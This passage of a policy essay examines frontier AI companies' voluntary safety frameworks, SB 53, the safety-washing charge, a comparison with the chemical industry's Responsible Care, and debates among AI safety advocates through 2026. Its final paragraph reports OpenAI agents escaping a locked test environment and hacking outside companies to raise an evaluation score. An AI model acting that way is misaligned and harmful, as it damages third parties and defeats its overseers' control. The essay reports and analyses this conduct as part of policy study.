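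Under SB 53 this incentive is probably modest because the penalties are small. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company earning $500 million, the smallest that the main duties cover, and is trivial for the largest developers. It is also too small to make a company keep a promise that has become very expensive, so the law is most effective at enforcing promises that cost little to keep. An EU fine could reach 3% of worldwide turnover, which gives companies a much stronger reason to comply and to be careful about what they write.

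Anthropic has dealt with the problem by writing two documents. Williams and Freund point out that it published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal obligations. The company can limit that document to promises it is sure it can keep, and put more ambitious goals in the RSP, where missing them is not in itself a violation. This reduces the legal risk of setting ambitious goals, but leaves those goals as voluntary as they were in 2023. SB 53 can still apply to them, because its ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk can cover what a company writes outside its compliance framework.

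There is little evidence that SB 53 led Anthropic to drop its pause commitment, although the company did so eight weeks after the law took effect. Karnofsky began pushing for the change in February 2025, seven months before Newsom signed the law, and the reasons he gave were unrelated to legal liability. Anthropic also had a separate compliance document, so it did not need to weaken the RSP for legal reasons.

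A minimum standard for the content of a framework would largely remove the incentive to write a weak one. SB 1047 included such a standard in its duty of reasonable care, and the EU code requires a state-of-the-art framework. Under either, a company gains less by deleting a promise, because a policy with too little in it may break the rules. SB 53 requires a company to address the listed subjects but lets it address them weakly. Pressure to do better has to come from outsiders who compare the published frameworks and embarrass the companies with the worst ones. The designers of the voluntary policies relied on the same pressure.

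### The federal proposals of autumn 2026

When Anthropic released version 3.0 of its RSP in February 2026, it set a goal of publishing proposals for a "regulatory ladder", rules that become stricter as the risk grows. Its draft legislation first became public through a leak on 16 October, when Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress.

Safety advocates called Anthropic's leaked AI safety bill weaker than the main bill already before Congress, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Under Anthropic's bill, evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also override some state laws. Anthropic conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and said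 it would rewrite it.

The leaked bill's most serious weakness is its rule on blocking models. Anthropic, with full access to Claude Opus 4 and months of testing, could not settle whether the model was dangerous, so a government lawyer would struggle to prove in court that a catastrophe was *imminent*. Anthropic's ASL-3 rule had put the burden of proof on the company, whereas the bill would have let a model go ahead when its danger was uncertain.

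Amodei proposed a considerably stronger plan for frontier companies on 30 November, in the essay announcing Anthropic's training delay. It includes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators who work inside the laboratories, and government power to block risky training. A company would also have to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

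The plan would create an outside body that can examine the evidence and stop a company, which is what the voluntary frameworks lacked most. It also marks a change for Anthropic, which in 2024 asked California to rely less on enforcement before harm occurs. The proposed wait is four to six times as long as the 14 days Anthropic voluntarily adopted as an experiment, but it would put each frontier developer at less of a competitive disadvantage because it would apply to all of them. Much would still depend on how "much stronger" is defined and how much evidence the government needs before it can block a training run. If the final text used the leaked bill's standard of proof, the new power might be almost impossible to use.

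David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios in *AI leaders beg* (2026). The usual worry is that large companies write rules that they can afford and smaller rivals cannot. That concern is fair for mandatory assessments and resident evaluators, which would cost a small company proportionally more. It applies less to the waiting period, which would mostly slow the leading companies. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk had backed Amodei's more general call for a slowdown in September. But OpenAI and Google had opposed SB 1047 while following their own frameworks, so their leaders' support for the general idea is weak evidence that the companies would support a particular bill. By early December, Congress had passed neither proposal.

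## The charge of safety-washing

Critics suspect safety-washing when a company follows its own safety framework but opposes a law that would require one. The word comes from "greenwashing", a 1980s term for companies exaggerating what they do for the environment. Members of the AI safety community were using "safety-washing" by 2022. Some also apply it to research that a company calls safety work but that mainly makes models more capable.

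The charge also comes from people who worry more about today's AI than about future catastrophes. In AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, Heidy Khlaaf, the institute's chief AI scientist, says that Anthropic was dropping a "veneer of safety" it had used to market itself. She thought the company's policies had focused from the beginning on possible disasters and neglected ordinary harms, such as chatbots' errors. This is partly a disagreement about which risks matter most, since a company could be sincerely worried about biological weapons and still do too little about fraud.

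Safety-washing doesn't require anyone to lie. A company can believe in its own policy and still get more credit for it than it deserves. Since outsiders can't read executives' minds, it is more useful to split the charge into three claims about what the pledges did:

- companies pledged only what they would have done anyway;
- the pledges delayed or weakened legislation;
- companies won trust and recruits with promises that did not bind them.

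These are not always true together. For example, a pledge could cost a company a lot of money and still hold back a better law, or it could change nothing without misleading anyone.

### Whether pledges change what companies do

The studies that scored AI companies against their pledges had no comparison group. Researchers found one in the chemical industry, which started its Responsible Care programme in October 1989.

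In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Polls showed that most people did not distinguish between chemical companies, and the share with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Jennifer Nash, who has compared such programmes, writes that trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that citizens and governments think lack self-control, can't be trusted or are inherently unsafe.

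*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) describes Responsible Care, a programme in which the Chemical Manufacturers Association required its roughly 180 members to adopt ten principles and six codes, which together contained more than 100 management practices. The codes prescribed activities but let each company choose its own targets. A member had to keep reducing its waste, but no code specified by how much, so a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Each company graded its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the result. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association's policy was to expel members that persistently ignored the programme, but it had never expelled anyone for this.

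Many economists expected such a programme to fail without penalties, because the worst polluters could join to hide their records and other members could adopt the codes on paper without doing the work. Other scholars thought informal pressure could replace penalties. They expected executives to be embarrassed to lag behind their peers, new norms to take hold inside companies, and members to learn better methods from one another. METR and Karnofsky had similar hopes for frontier safety frameworks.

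King and Lenox tested these predictions by comparing toxic emissions from the plants of participating and non-participating companies, adjusting for each plant's size and line of business. They found no evidence that taking part made companies improve faster, and participants improved more slowly than the others. They concluded that effective self-regulation "is difficult to maintain without explicit sanctions".

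According to Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), Lenox thought the whole industry had been getting cleaner, mainly because of public pressure and more efficient production. So the finding doesn't mean that members became dirtier, only that Responsible Care doesn't seem to have added to the improvement. Companies also chose whether to join, so members may have differed from non-members in ways that the comparison missed. *Policing Pollution* (Cunningham, 1994) had raised similar doubts by identifying collective action problems in the programme, though it also called the programme far-reaching and sophisticated.

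The programme's defenders told the Duke Chronicle that the industry had later replaced the old codes with a new management system and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification. King argues in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that such programmes work when campaign groups or the threat of regulation put pressure on members, outsiders check compliance, and members have somewhere to negotiate new rules. He also cites a federal government report that credited his and Lenox's research with directly helping to improve Responsible Care.

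The US nuclear industry had an arrangement of this kind. Its self-regulatory body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, twice showed its assessment of a member company to the federal regulator, which ordered a shutdown in one case. The companies still largely policed themselves, but a government agency could act on what they found.

Responsible Care had a lot in common with the frontier safety frameworks. AI companies also chose their own targets and graded their own progress, and no one expelled the six Seoul signatories that never published a framework. But there are two important differences, and they have opposite implications.

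King and Lenox worried that a common code creates a "smoke screen", because every member can display the same label whatever it does. AI companies, by contrast, publish separate policies under their own names, and researchers can compare them line by line, as SaferAI did. There are also far fewer leading AI companies than Responsible Care had members, so a bad policy is easier to notice.

On the other hand, outsiders find it much harder to observe what AI companies do than what chemical companies did. King and Lenox could use emissions figures for individual plants. Nobody publishes comparable figures on how well AI companies protect their model weights, and the catastrophes that the frameworks are meant to prevent are too rare to count. Voluntary commitments can hide poor performance only while outsiders can't judge it, so it is easier for AI companies to use them this way.

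The best evidence against the claim that pledges change nothing is that Anthropic adopted its ASL-3 safeguards even though they used computing power and staff time and inconvenienced customers. Some of Anthropic's harsher critics accept that it makes real sacrifices. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, writes that it sometimes does things he greatly appreciates, "including at substantial cost", though he still considers its safety culture inadequate.

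The claim is therefore probably right about much of the White House list, which leading companies could satisfy largely by continuing what they were already doing, and wrong about ASL-3. Nobody knows whether it is right about most other companies' frameworks. King and Lenox studied a different industry and a different kind of harm, but their result is a good reason to doubt that a policy without penalties has changed anything until the company can point to a specific change.

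### Pledging to avoid a law

A company can have a financial reason to make a pledge that it would never make for safety's sake. Suppose a proposed law would cost an AI company 100 and has a 50% chance of passing, so its expected cost is 50. If the company makes a pledge that costs 20 and reduces the law's chance of passing to 20%, its total expected cost falls to 40, with 20 for the pledge and 20 for the remaining risk of the law. At this price, any pledge that cuts the law's chance of passing by more than 20 percentage points lowers the company's expected cost.

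The same pledge may leave the public worse off. Suppose the law would prevent harm worth 300, and the pledge alone would prevent harm worth 40.

| | Company's expected cost | Harm the public can expect to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| No pledge, 50% chance of the law | 50 | 150 |
| Pledge, 20% chance of the law | 40 | 92 |

The 92 combines a 20% chance of preventing 300 with an 80% chance of preventing 40. For the public to be no worse off, the pledge would have to prevent harm worth at least 112.5, or three-eighths of what the law would prevent. A company could therefore spend real money on a pledge and reduce some risk, but still leave people less safe than if it had promised nothing. So evidence that companies bore costs doesn't settle whether their pledges were good for the public.

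A company can have less reason to pledge when several companies face the same law. Suppose it takes five pledges to cut the law's chance of passing by 30 points, six points each. A company that pledged alone would spend 20 to save 6. If the other four pledge, the fifth still does best by staying out, since its expected cost is then 26 instead of 40. This is free riding, one of the problems that Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, attributes to the whole industry often bearing the cost when it fails to regulate itself.

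An industry can overcome free-riding if someone organises the pledges. The chemical companies had a trade association, founded in 1872 to protect its members from harmful regulation. A very large company may also benefit from acting even if others don't, because it has so much to lose from the industry's bad reputation. King and Lenox give DuPont as an example.

The AI case is harder to fit to this theory because the White House organised the voluntary commitments of July 2023. The companies may have hoped that signing would prevent legislation, but the officials who invited them to sign said they wanted more legislation.

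Pledges can also make a law more likely, as the designers of if-then commitments hoped. A company that already does what a bill requires has less reason to oppose it and may want its rivals to bear the same costs. Gaps in companies' voluntary reporting also became an argument for SB 53.

A bill that failed because legislators thought the pledges were enough would show that pledges delayed a law. SB 1047 is the best candidate, but Newsom's stated reasons for vetoing it concerned the size and cost of the models it covered and how companies used them. The EU went ahead with binding rules despite the White House and Seoul commitments. The change of president in January 2025 and the new administration's emphasis on growth explain the lack of federal legislation better than any pledge does.

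The idea that the pledges weakened the laws that passed is more plausible. After more demanding versions failed, California and New York required large developers to publish and follow frameworks of their own choosing. The company policies gave politicians a ready compromise that let them act on AI without requiring much of the leading companies. But without the policies, the result might have been a stricter law, a different weak law or no law, and we can't tell from the record which it would have been.

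The claim that pledges delayed legislation remains unproven. The claim that they helped set a low standard for the American state laws is plausible, but the evidence is mostly that those laws closely resemble what companies were already doing.

### How binding Anthropic's promise was said to be

The complaint about trust and recruits mostly concerns Anthropic, because it depended more than its rivals on people who cared about catastrophic risk. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that most of its early employees came from the AI safety community, which the company counted among its closest allies for most of its history. A promise to pause could matter a great deal to someone deciding whether to join a company building the technology they feared.

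The written promise was firm, but the board could revoke it by changing the policy, as anyone who read the whole document could see.

People who relied on what employees told them may have formed a different impression. When Anthropic dropped the pause commitment in February 2026, Karnofsky acknowledged in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that it had been easy to get the impression that the company was binding itself irrevocably ("binding ourselves to the mast"), and that Anthropic was responsible for this. He wrote that he had never seen a substantial voluntary pause as a core goal of such policies and had always expected the RSP to change. Had he known that people would regard any loosening as dishonourable, he wrote, he would have pushed for a far less ambitious policy.

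Oliver Habryka replied in the comments that the change was "a meaningful breaking of a promise". He conceded that the text had always allowed Anthropic to revise the policy, but complained that people who predicted it would do so had often been dismissed and insulted. He cited a public exchange as an example and said that, in his experience, such conversations were routine. He made an exception for Karnofsky, whose comments on the subject he had found clear and consistent.

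Evan Hubinger's October 2023 defence of the policy is a useful check on Habryka's claim because Hubinger worked at Anthropic and was writing in public. His essay partly supports Habryka, since a reader who saw him call RSPs "pauses done right" could reasonably conclude that Anthropic had promised to pause.

But Hubinger described the RSP as a promise to pause that would become binding only through law. The two men's positions are surprisingly compatible, since a promise can be real without being enforceable. They differ over how much Anthropic's staff encouraged people to expect that the company would keep its promise even when that became expensive.

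Habryka's account of private conversations comes from one person who was already a critic. Wishful thinking could also explain some of the misunderstanding among outsiders and Anthropic's own staff, many of whom wanted the promise to be binding. Most people know that companies change their policies. But Karnofsky's admission makes it hard to blame only the audience, since he had no obvious reason to concede the point if it were false.

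Habryka's reading also fits the ordinary meaning of the words better. When a company publicly commits not to do something dangerous, people normally assume it won't withdraw the commitment just because keeping it has become hard. A right to amend the policy covers mistakes and new information, but it is at best unclear whether it also covers the situation the promise was made for. Anthropic could easily have clarified this in 2023.

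Anthropic has also been accused of making it harder for former employees to warn others. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, repeats a critic's report that the company put non-disparagement clauses in severance agreements and backed off only after the public criticised OpenAI for a similar practice. If so, some of the people best placed to say how seriously Anthropic took its promises had a legal reason not to criticise it.

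Nobody has measured how many people joined or supported Anthropic because of the pause commitment. Employees had other good reasons to work there, including interesting research and, increasingly, money. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) puts the combined equity of the company's 5,300 employees at an estimated $232 billion.

### The statement of November 2026

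The Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement* on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading in a sale that raised a record $81.3 billion. The center had also organised the 2023 statement on extinction that Anthropic's Dario Amodei signed. *The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses Anthropic of racing to build AI that improves itself while warning that such AI could escape human control. It says Anthropic uses "safety branding" to court investors, employees and the public, although the company has "quietly weakened its safety pledges" and lobbied for self-serving regulation. It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company".

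*Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (Center for AI Safety, 2026) announced the statement. According to *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026), the organisers cited Anthropic's decision in February to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. They also said that Anthropic had lobbied to weaken AI safety bills and had presented self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage.

More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). They included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker, Max Tegmark, Nate Soares and the leaders of several groups that campaign for a pause. Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible, also signed. The range of signatories shows how widely people distrusted Anthropic's claims about itself, but it doesn't make the individual accusations more likely to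 be true. Many signatories were distinguished in fields such as pure mathematics and had no special knowledge of Anthropic's conduct, and some led other AI companies.

The accusation about weakened pledges is accurate, though the word "quietly" is only partly fair. Anthropic announced the February change openly, and Karnofsky defended it at length. The company had been much less open about some earlier changes, such as when it removed its promise about ASL-4 in October 2024.

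In the statement's introduction, the signatories accuse Anthropic and its rivals of racing. They single out Anthropic because it alone presents itself as an AI safety company and uses that reputation for commercial and political ends, and they don't claim that it is less careful than the others. Anthropic could have the best framework in the industry, as SaferAI's grading suggested, and still fall short of what its reputation for safety leads people to expect.

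The day after the statement appeared, Soares (2026) made a related argument in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*. He says he has no confident answer to whether it is moral to build dangerous technology because someone else would build it less safely. But he thinks a company that makes this excuse has an even greater duty to do everything in its power to "change the circumstances". On this view, Anthropic's safeguards matter less than whether it tells the public plainly how dangerous the situation is. Soares complains that Amodei changed the subject when an interviewer asked him in September whether AI could kill everyone.

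That is a fair criticism of an interview, but Anthropic was blunter in its prospectus. There it warned investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to society" and that its own safeguards might be inadequate. A company trying to hide the danger from investors would be unlikely to include these warnings, although companies also have legal reasons to list every serious risk before they sell shares.

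Anthropic has defended its record in general terms. A spokesperson told Nolan, for an article published ten days after the statement, that the company had tried to create "a race to the top on safety" by showing that it could build AI carefully and still succeed commercially, and that it remained true to this vision. This defence does not address the accusation about pledges.

NPR reports that on the day of the listing, Amodei promised to pace the training and deployment of AI systems, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that they were safe and would remain under human control. He said the company would not bend to business or political pressure. Eleven days later he announced the delay to Anthropic's next model, which suggests that he meant at least some of what he said.

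Taken literally, though, his promise goes further than Anthropic's current RSP, which contains no general duty to pause. The promise sets no threshold and gives no outsider a say in whether Anthropic has kept it. Legal experts told NPR that the company's own safeguards might also fail. All seven co-founders and a majority of voting shareholders can together dissolve the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School thought founders and employees could use this to win a dispute over delaying a model. Amodei was again asking people to trust a promise that his company could withdraw, nine months after it had withdrawn a similar one.

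Anthropic's best defence is that its critics could make this case only because it published so much. They compared successive versions of a public document, some with the company's own list of changes. DeepSeek and Alibaba published no framework, so nobody can accuse them of weakening one. If critics punish broken promises more than a refusal to make any, companies may learn not to make them. Karnofsky had a similar worry when he wrote that people should judge each revision on its merits and not assume that a change is bad.

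But promises also lose their value if companies can drop them without consequence. King and Lenox compared self-regulation to a market in which buyers can't tell good products from bad ones. If outsiders can't tell which companies will keep their word, honest companies get no credit. Criticism of Anthropic in 2026 was one of the few penalties available for dropping a promise.

The claim about trust is the best supported of the three, at least for Anthropic. Statements by the company and its employees led people to expect more than the policy guaranteed, and a senior adviser has accepted responsibility on its behalf. There is no good evidence that Anthropic set out to deceive anyone, since it disclosed from the first day that its board could change the policy. There is also no reliable way to tell how many recruits or allies it would have had if it had said from the beginning that it intended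 to pause unless competition made pausing too damaging.

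## How support among AI safety advocates rose and fell

Members of the AI safety community wrote many of the frontier safety frameworks, ran the capability evaluations and staffed the teams that had to put safeguards in place, so the approach depended heavily on their support. By 2026 some of its early supporters had given up on it. The community had never fully agreed on the approach, though, so the fall in support is easy to exaggerate.

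### How much agreement there was

The best evidence from before the first RSP is a survey by the Centre for the Governance of AI. Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, invited 92 experts to take part between 26 April and 8 May 2023, and 51 replied. About half of those who replied worked at AI companies. They rated up to 50 statements about what the developers of the most advanced AI should do. These are some of the results:

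| Practice | Share who agreed |
|---|---|
| Test models for dangerous capabilities | 98% |
| Let third parties audit models | 98% |
| Pause development on detecting sufficiently dangerous capabilities | 92% |
| Eventually match the security of intelligence agencies | 88% |
| Register large training runs with a government body | 78% |
| Notify a government body before deploying a powerful model | 73% |
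| Notify other AI companies before deploying a powerful model | 42% |

METR's September 2023 proposal therefore combined ideas that most of these experts already favoured. Schuett and colleagues also sketched how such practices could become law. Companies would experiment, and best practices would emerge and inform formal standards, which legislators would then adopt. Supporters of RSPs later hoped for much the same sequence.

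Some of the agreement came from the wording. Almost anyone can accept that a company should pause if it finds "sufficiently dangerous" capabilities, because the statement leaves open what is sufficient and who decides. Schuett and colleagues suspected that abstract wording had raised agreement, and thought they had probably favoured experts they already knew when choosing whom to survey. On a scale from −2 to 2, support for pausing averaged 1.4 among respondents from AI companies and 1.9 among everyone else, though there were so few respondents that the difference could be chance. The statements also did not specify whether companies should adopt these practices voluntarily or be required to by law.

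Bengio, Hinton and other prominent researchers (2023), in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, called on major AI companies to promptly make detailed if-then commitments "to bridge the time until regulations are complete". *Science* published the paper on 20 May 2024, the day before the Seoul commitments were announced. Bengio, Hinton and their 23 co-authors wanted outsiders to scrutinise the commitments and regulators to use the best ones to set standards for everyone.

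Bengio and colleagues endorsed voluntary commitments as a stopgap, but gave them only one short paragraph and spent much more space on what governments should do. They wanted governments to be ready to license the development of exceptionally capable systems and to halt it if worrying capabilities appeared. Developers would have to show that their plans kept risks within acceptable limits. The paper also applied if-then reasoning to law by calling for policies that take effect automatically when AI reaches certain capabilities.

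Other advocates thought voluntary commitments were the wrong thing to ask for, even as a stopgap. *Taking control* (2023), a report offered as input to the British AI summit that November, argued that "responsible scaling" and other voluntary commitments would be insufficient. It called for developers to provide affirmative evidence that their systems were safe. Oliver Habryka, Nate Soares and Simeon Campos published their own objections to RSPs that autumn.

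So there was a near-consensus that companies should test for dangerous abilities and stop if they found them. Many respected researchers also thought voluntary promises would help until laws arrived. Neither the survey nor the *Science* paper shows agreement that these promises deserved most of the community's effort.

### The dispute over talent and funding

In February 2026, commenters on Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* argued over whether responsible scaling policies had received most of AI safety advocates' effort. Habryka wrote that, about three years earlier, the community could either have told policymakers that AI was already advancing too fast and asked them to slow it down, or sought conditional promises from people who did not yet believe in the danger.

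Habryka thought most of the community's resources had gone into the conditional plan. Under this plan, evaluation groups such as METR and Apollo Research would supply the tests, and people in companies and governments would write the commitments. When another commenter questioned this, he estimated that around 60% of talent and funding had moved to such plans. He called the effort "a huge waste of resources" and said "if-then commitments are dead".

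The 60% figure is Habryka's impression. He had some basis for it, since he had evaluated grants to METR and Apollo and recalled that the case for RSPs seemed central to them. But nobody in the exchange produced figures on grants or hiring.

Habryka's other estimates also fit poorly with the 60%. He believed almost half of all AI safety talent worked at Anthropic, and at first wrote that most safety work there revolved around the RSP. Karnofsky replied that this did not sound "remotely right", because the RSP had organised much of the work but was not the reason for it. Habryka then lowered his estimate to 15–20% of the work at Anthropic.

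A fifth of Anthropic's half is a tenth of the community's talent. To reach 60%, nearly everyone outside Anthropic would have had to be working on if-then commitments, and Habryka agreed that many people were doing other things. The figure could still be right if funding was much more concentrated on these commitments than talent was, or if he meant to exclude company staff, as he did at one point in the exchange.

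Beth Barnes, who founded METR, disputed that her organisation had used up much of the community's talent. She thought only two or three of its current employees had worked full-time on technical AI safety before joining. Another commenter named 14 staff members, including Barnes, who had been involved in AI safety for years. Barnes conceded that her wording had been too strong, but argued that most of the 14 had not held full-time technical jobs in the field. For comparison, she listed 30 people at Anthropic who she believed had several years of such experience. Habryka agreed that METR had absorbed fewer people than Anthropic or OpenAI, but considered technical experience too narrow a measure. He thought the community had a greater need for people who could communicate well or start organisations.

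Critics also questioned what the evaluation groups had been working towards. Karnofsky pointed out that interest in capability evaluations came before if-then commitments, and that the tests have other uses. Another commenter thought METR and Apollo had moved away from the strategy at least a year earlier. Habryka agreed that the groups' focus had shifted, but believed they had originally attracted much of their talent and money because of RSPs.

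Payroll records could not fully settle this disagreement, because it is partly about motives. Someone who built a test for biological weapons knowledge in 2024 might have meant it for an RSP, a regulator or the public, and the test would have been much the same in each case. If-then commitments probably shaped a large share of the community's work but were the main purpose of a much smaller share.

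### Whether a more direct approach had done better

Karnofsky accepted that political will to slow AI was much weaker than he had hoped, and that some of the founding hopes for RSPs now looked untenable. But he thought events counted even more heavily against the movement for an immediate pause. He also argued that a global pause in 2023 would have been worse than one at the point where the original RSP called for it, because researchers would have lost years of useful alignment work with almost no reduction in catastrophic risk.

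Habryka answered that he had never expected governments to agree on a sudden pause in 2023. He had wanted measures that would start slowing development immediately, such as liability for harms, moratoriums on data centres and taxes on AI chips. He cited SB 1047 and calls for data centre moratoriums from Bernie Sanders and other members of Congress as signs of progress, though he thought some of their reasons were confused.

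Karnofsky thought Habryka was comparing a narrow plan with a very broad one. He thought the plan built on testing and safeguards had achieved more, whether both plans were defined narrowly or both broadly.

Karnofsky is right about which ideas became law. But Habryka judges a policy by how much it slows AI development, and by that measure neither approach had achieved much by February 2026. The comparison is also unfair if Habryka is even roughly right about resources, because the approach with more people behind it should have achieved more. One commenter, who had campaigned for a conditional treaty and would gladly have accepted an unconditional pause, saw no political will for either.

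### When support fell, and why

Some of the people closest to the policies had doubts by early 2025, about a year before the public argument. Karnofsky began pushing Anthropic to rewrite its RSP in February 2025. Chris Painter of METR was still trying to repair the approach, and he devoted part of a talk, *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* (2025), to problems with it as a whole that his team would be working on that year.

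By early 2026, some advocates had publicly changed their minds about RSPs. One person who had argued with Habryka about them conceded that Habryka's perspective had "aged better than mine", but still disagreed with significant parts of his argument. Evan Hubinger wrote that people should now put less weight on the original case for RSPs, because it relied heavily on regulation that had become extremely unlikely. Hubinger had once predicted a substantial chance that Anthropic's commitments would force it to pause, and Habryka had opened a prediction market on the question. The market stood at about 0% by 1 April 2026, according to Mowshowitz.

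If something caused the first doubts, it should have happened by early 2025.

| Possible cause | Main dates | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Political turn | SB 1047 veto, September 2024; executive order revoked, January 2025; Paris summit, February 2025 | Before the first doubts or at the same time |
| Competition | METR proposed an exception for it in 2023; OpenAI and Google DeepMind added clauses about rivals in 2025 | Present throughout |
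| Inconclusive tests | Anthropic admitted problems with its safety buffer, October 2024; ambiguous results for Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Partly before, mostly after |
| Shorter forecasts | By February 2026, Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing the next thresholds within two years | Hard to date; the clearest evidence is later |
| Partial success in law | EU code, July 2025; SB 53, September 2025 | After |
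| Lost trust | Anthropic dropped its pause commitment, February 2026 | After, except among early critics |

The change in politics best fits the timing of the rise and fall in support. Karnofsky recalled that responsible scaling policies appeared when the prospects for strong regulation were roughly at their peak. Britain was about to hold its AI Safety Summit, where King Charles would compare AI to the discovery of fire, and President Biden was about to sign his executive order.

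The Paris summit of 10 and 11 February 2025, which its French hosts called the AI Action Summit, shifted the emphasis away from safety. US Vice President JD Vance said he had come to discuss AI's opportunities, not its safety, and the United States and Britain declined to sign the final declaration. The Seoul signatories had promised to publish their frameworks by this summit, so their deadline arrived as governments were losing interest in safety.

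This turn began before Paris, with the SB 1047 veto and the end of Biden's order. Together, these events removed much of what supporters of RSPs had been counting on. Christiano and Hubinger had both defended the policies in 2023 largely as a way to help regulation along. Sam Bowman, an Anthropic researcher whom Mowshowitz quotes, similarly attributed the company's new policy to an environment "less promising than we'd expected for policy and coordination". Karnofsky, however, put more weight on flaws in the RSP's design.

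The designers had worried about competition from the beginning, so it cannot explain the change by itself. It became a more serious objection once a law binding every company looked unlikely. Until then, a company could hope that it would not have to pause alone for long.

**Inconclusive tests** were also a known problem. Bengio and colleagues had warned that evaluations could sometimes demonstrate dangerous capabilities but could not reliably rule them out. Then, in 2025, Anthropic had to act on an ambiguous result. That experience came too late to explain why Karnofsky first wanted to change the policy, but it made the case for changing it much stronger.

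Shorter forecasts of when powerful AI would arrive probably mattered too, though their effect is hard to separate from that of politics. Karnofsky had thought some of the safeguards in RSPs were unachievable if powerful AI arrived very soon, but had supported asking for them anyway, expecting people to "figure something out" if that happened without regulation. That plan became much weaker as the next thresholds came closer. Shorter forecasts do not favour any one alternative, since they can make a pause seem more urgent but also make people more reluctant to let a rival get ahead.

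The weakest explanation for the fall in support is that new laws made the pledges unnecessary. The first doubts came before the laws, and Karnofsky cited the laws as achievements of the approach. The pledges were still needed because SB 53 does not require a company to pause, which was what many disappointed supporters had cared about most.

**Lost trust** mainly confirmed a decline in support that had already begun. Anthropic's decision in February 2026 can't have caused doubts that began a year earlier, and some critics had never trusted the company's policy. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that he would probably feel betrayed if he had ever had "the faintest, tiniest credence" in it.

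The decision mattered more to people who had relied on what the company's staff told them. Ruben Bloom, who helps run LessWrong, recalled hearing from Anthropic employees in 2022 that the company would not push the frontier of AI capabilities. He wrote that after Anthropic abandoned this, the RSP became the new reason to trust the company, and that now this reason was gone too. Someone in his position would find a third promise hard to believe even if the politics improved.

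### Where the effort went next

Advocates who gave up on unilateral promises disagreed about what should replace them. Habryka wanted people to argue directly to policymakers for slowing AI. In a comment that Mowshowitz reproduces, David Dalrymple, an AI safety researcher known online as davidad, said instead that racing had become the best way to make things go well for most people now alive. He called voluntary slowdowns "a nice idea in 2024", when they might have been small steps towards an international agreement, but he thought this was no longer plausible.

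Some of the effort went into transparency requirements, which California and New York enacted in 2025. Hubinger described Anthropic's 2026 policy as a move from a plan based on regulation to one based on transparency.

Relying on transparency makes independent measurement more important. By February 2026, Habryka thought most of METR's effort was going into work such as its time-horizon evaluations, which estimate the length of tasks an AI system can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. Barnes described METR's strategy as continually assessing how dangerous current and near-future systems are. She wanted METR to be "boring and neutral" and to explain more than it persuaded. If political will grew later, METR's work could make the response better informed.

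Habryka appreciated the work but found it unclear how it would make the world safer. Later in 2026, METR found that Anthropic had publicly understated its acceleration. This partly answers Habryka's doubt, because few outsiders could have discovered the understatement, but METR had no power to make Anthropic act on the finding.

The call for a slowdown then came from inside the companies. On 28 July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. It had 1,134 signatories that day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and 1,324 by 2 August, according to Willison (2026). The signatories included Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Ilya Sutskever, who had once led OpenAI's Superalignment team. Anca Dragan, Google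 DeepMind's head of AI safety, also signed. She had co-written the *Science* paper and helped announce her company's first framework.

The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not yet ask any company to slow down. They were most worried about AI systems that design their own successors faster than people can understand or control them.

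Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, had talked to many of the signatories. He told Nolan (2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*) that they wanted to be able to slow down at some point, with support from a third party, but did not want a pause. Mowshowitz had declared in April that Anthropic's experiment with binding itself was over. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, he strongly endorsed the signatories' request and would have gone somewhat further.

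*Pacing the Frontier* is therefore closer to an if-then commitment than to the 2023 letter that demanded an immediate six-month pause. Its signatories accepted that a slowdown might become necessary and wanted to prepare for it. Unlike an RSP, the plan would cover every leading company and involve governments from the start. Experts told Nolan that no company could credibly slow down alone, and that a neutral party would have to verify that they were all slowing down. But *Pacing the Frontier* set no threshold for starting a slowdown, so its signatories could still disagree later about when to begin.

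The subject had become urgent on 21 July, when OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a higher score on an evaluation. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and said it had forced OpenAI to pause its model training. He later said the company might have to pace AI development to give society time to adapt.

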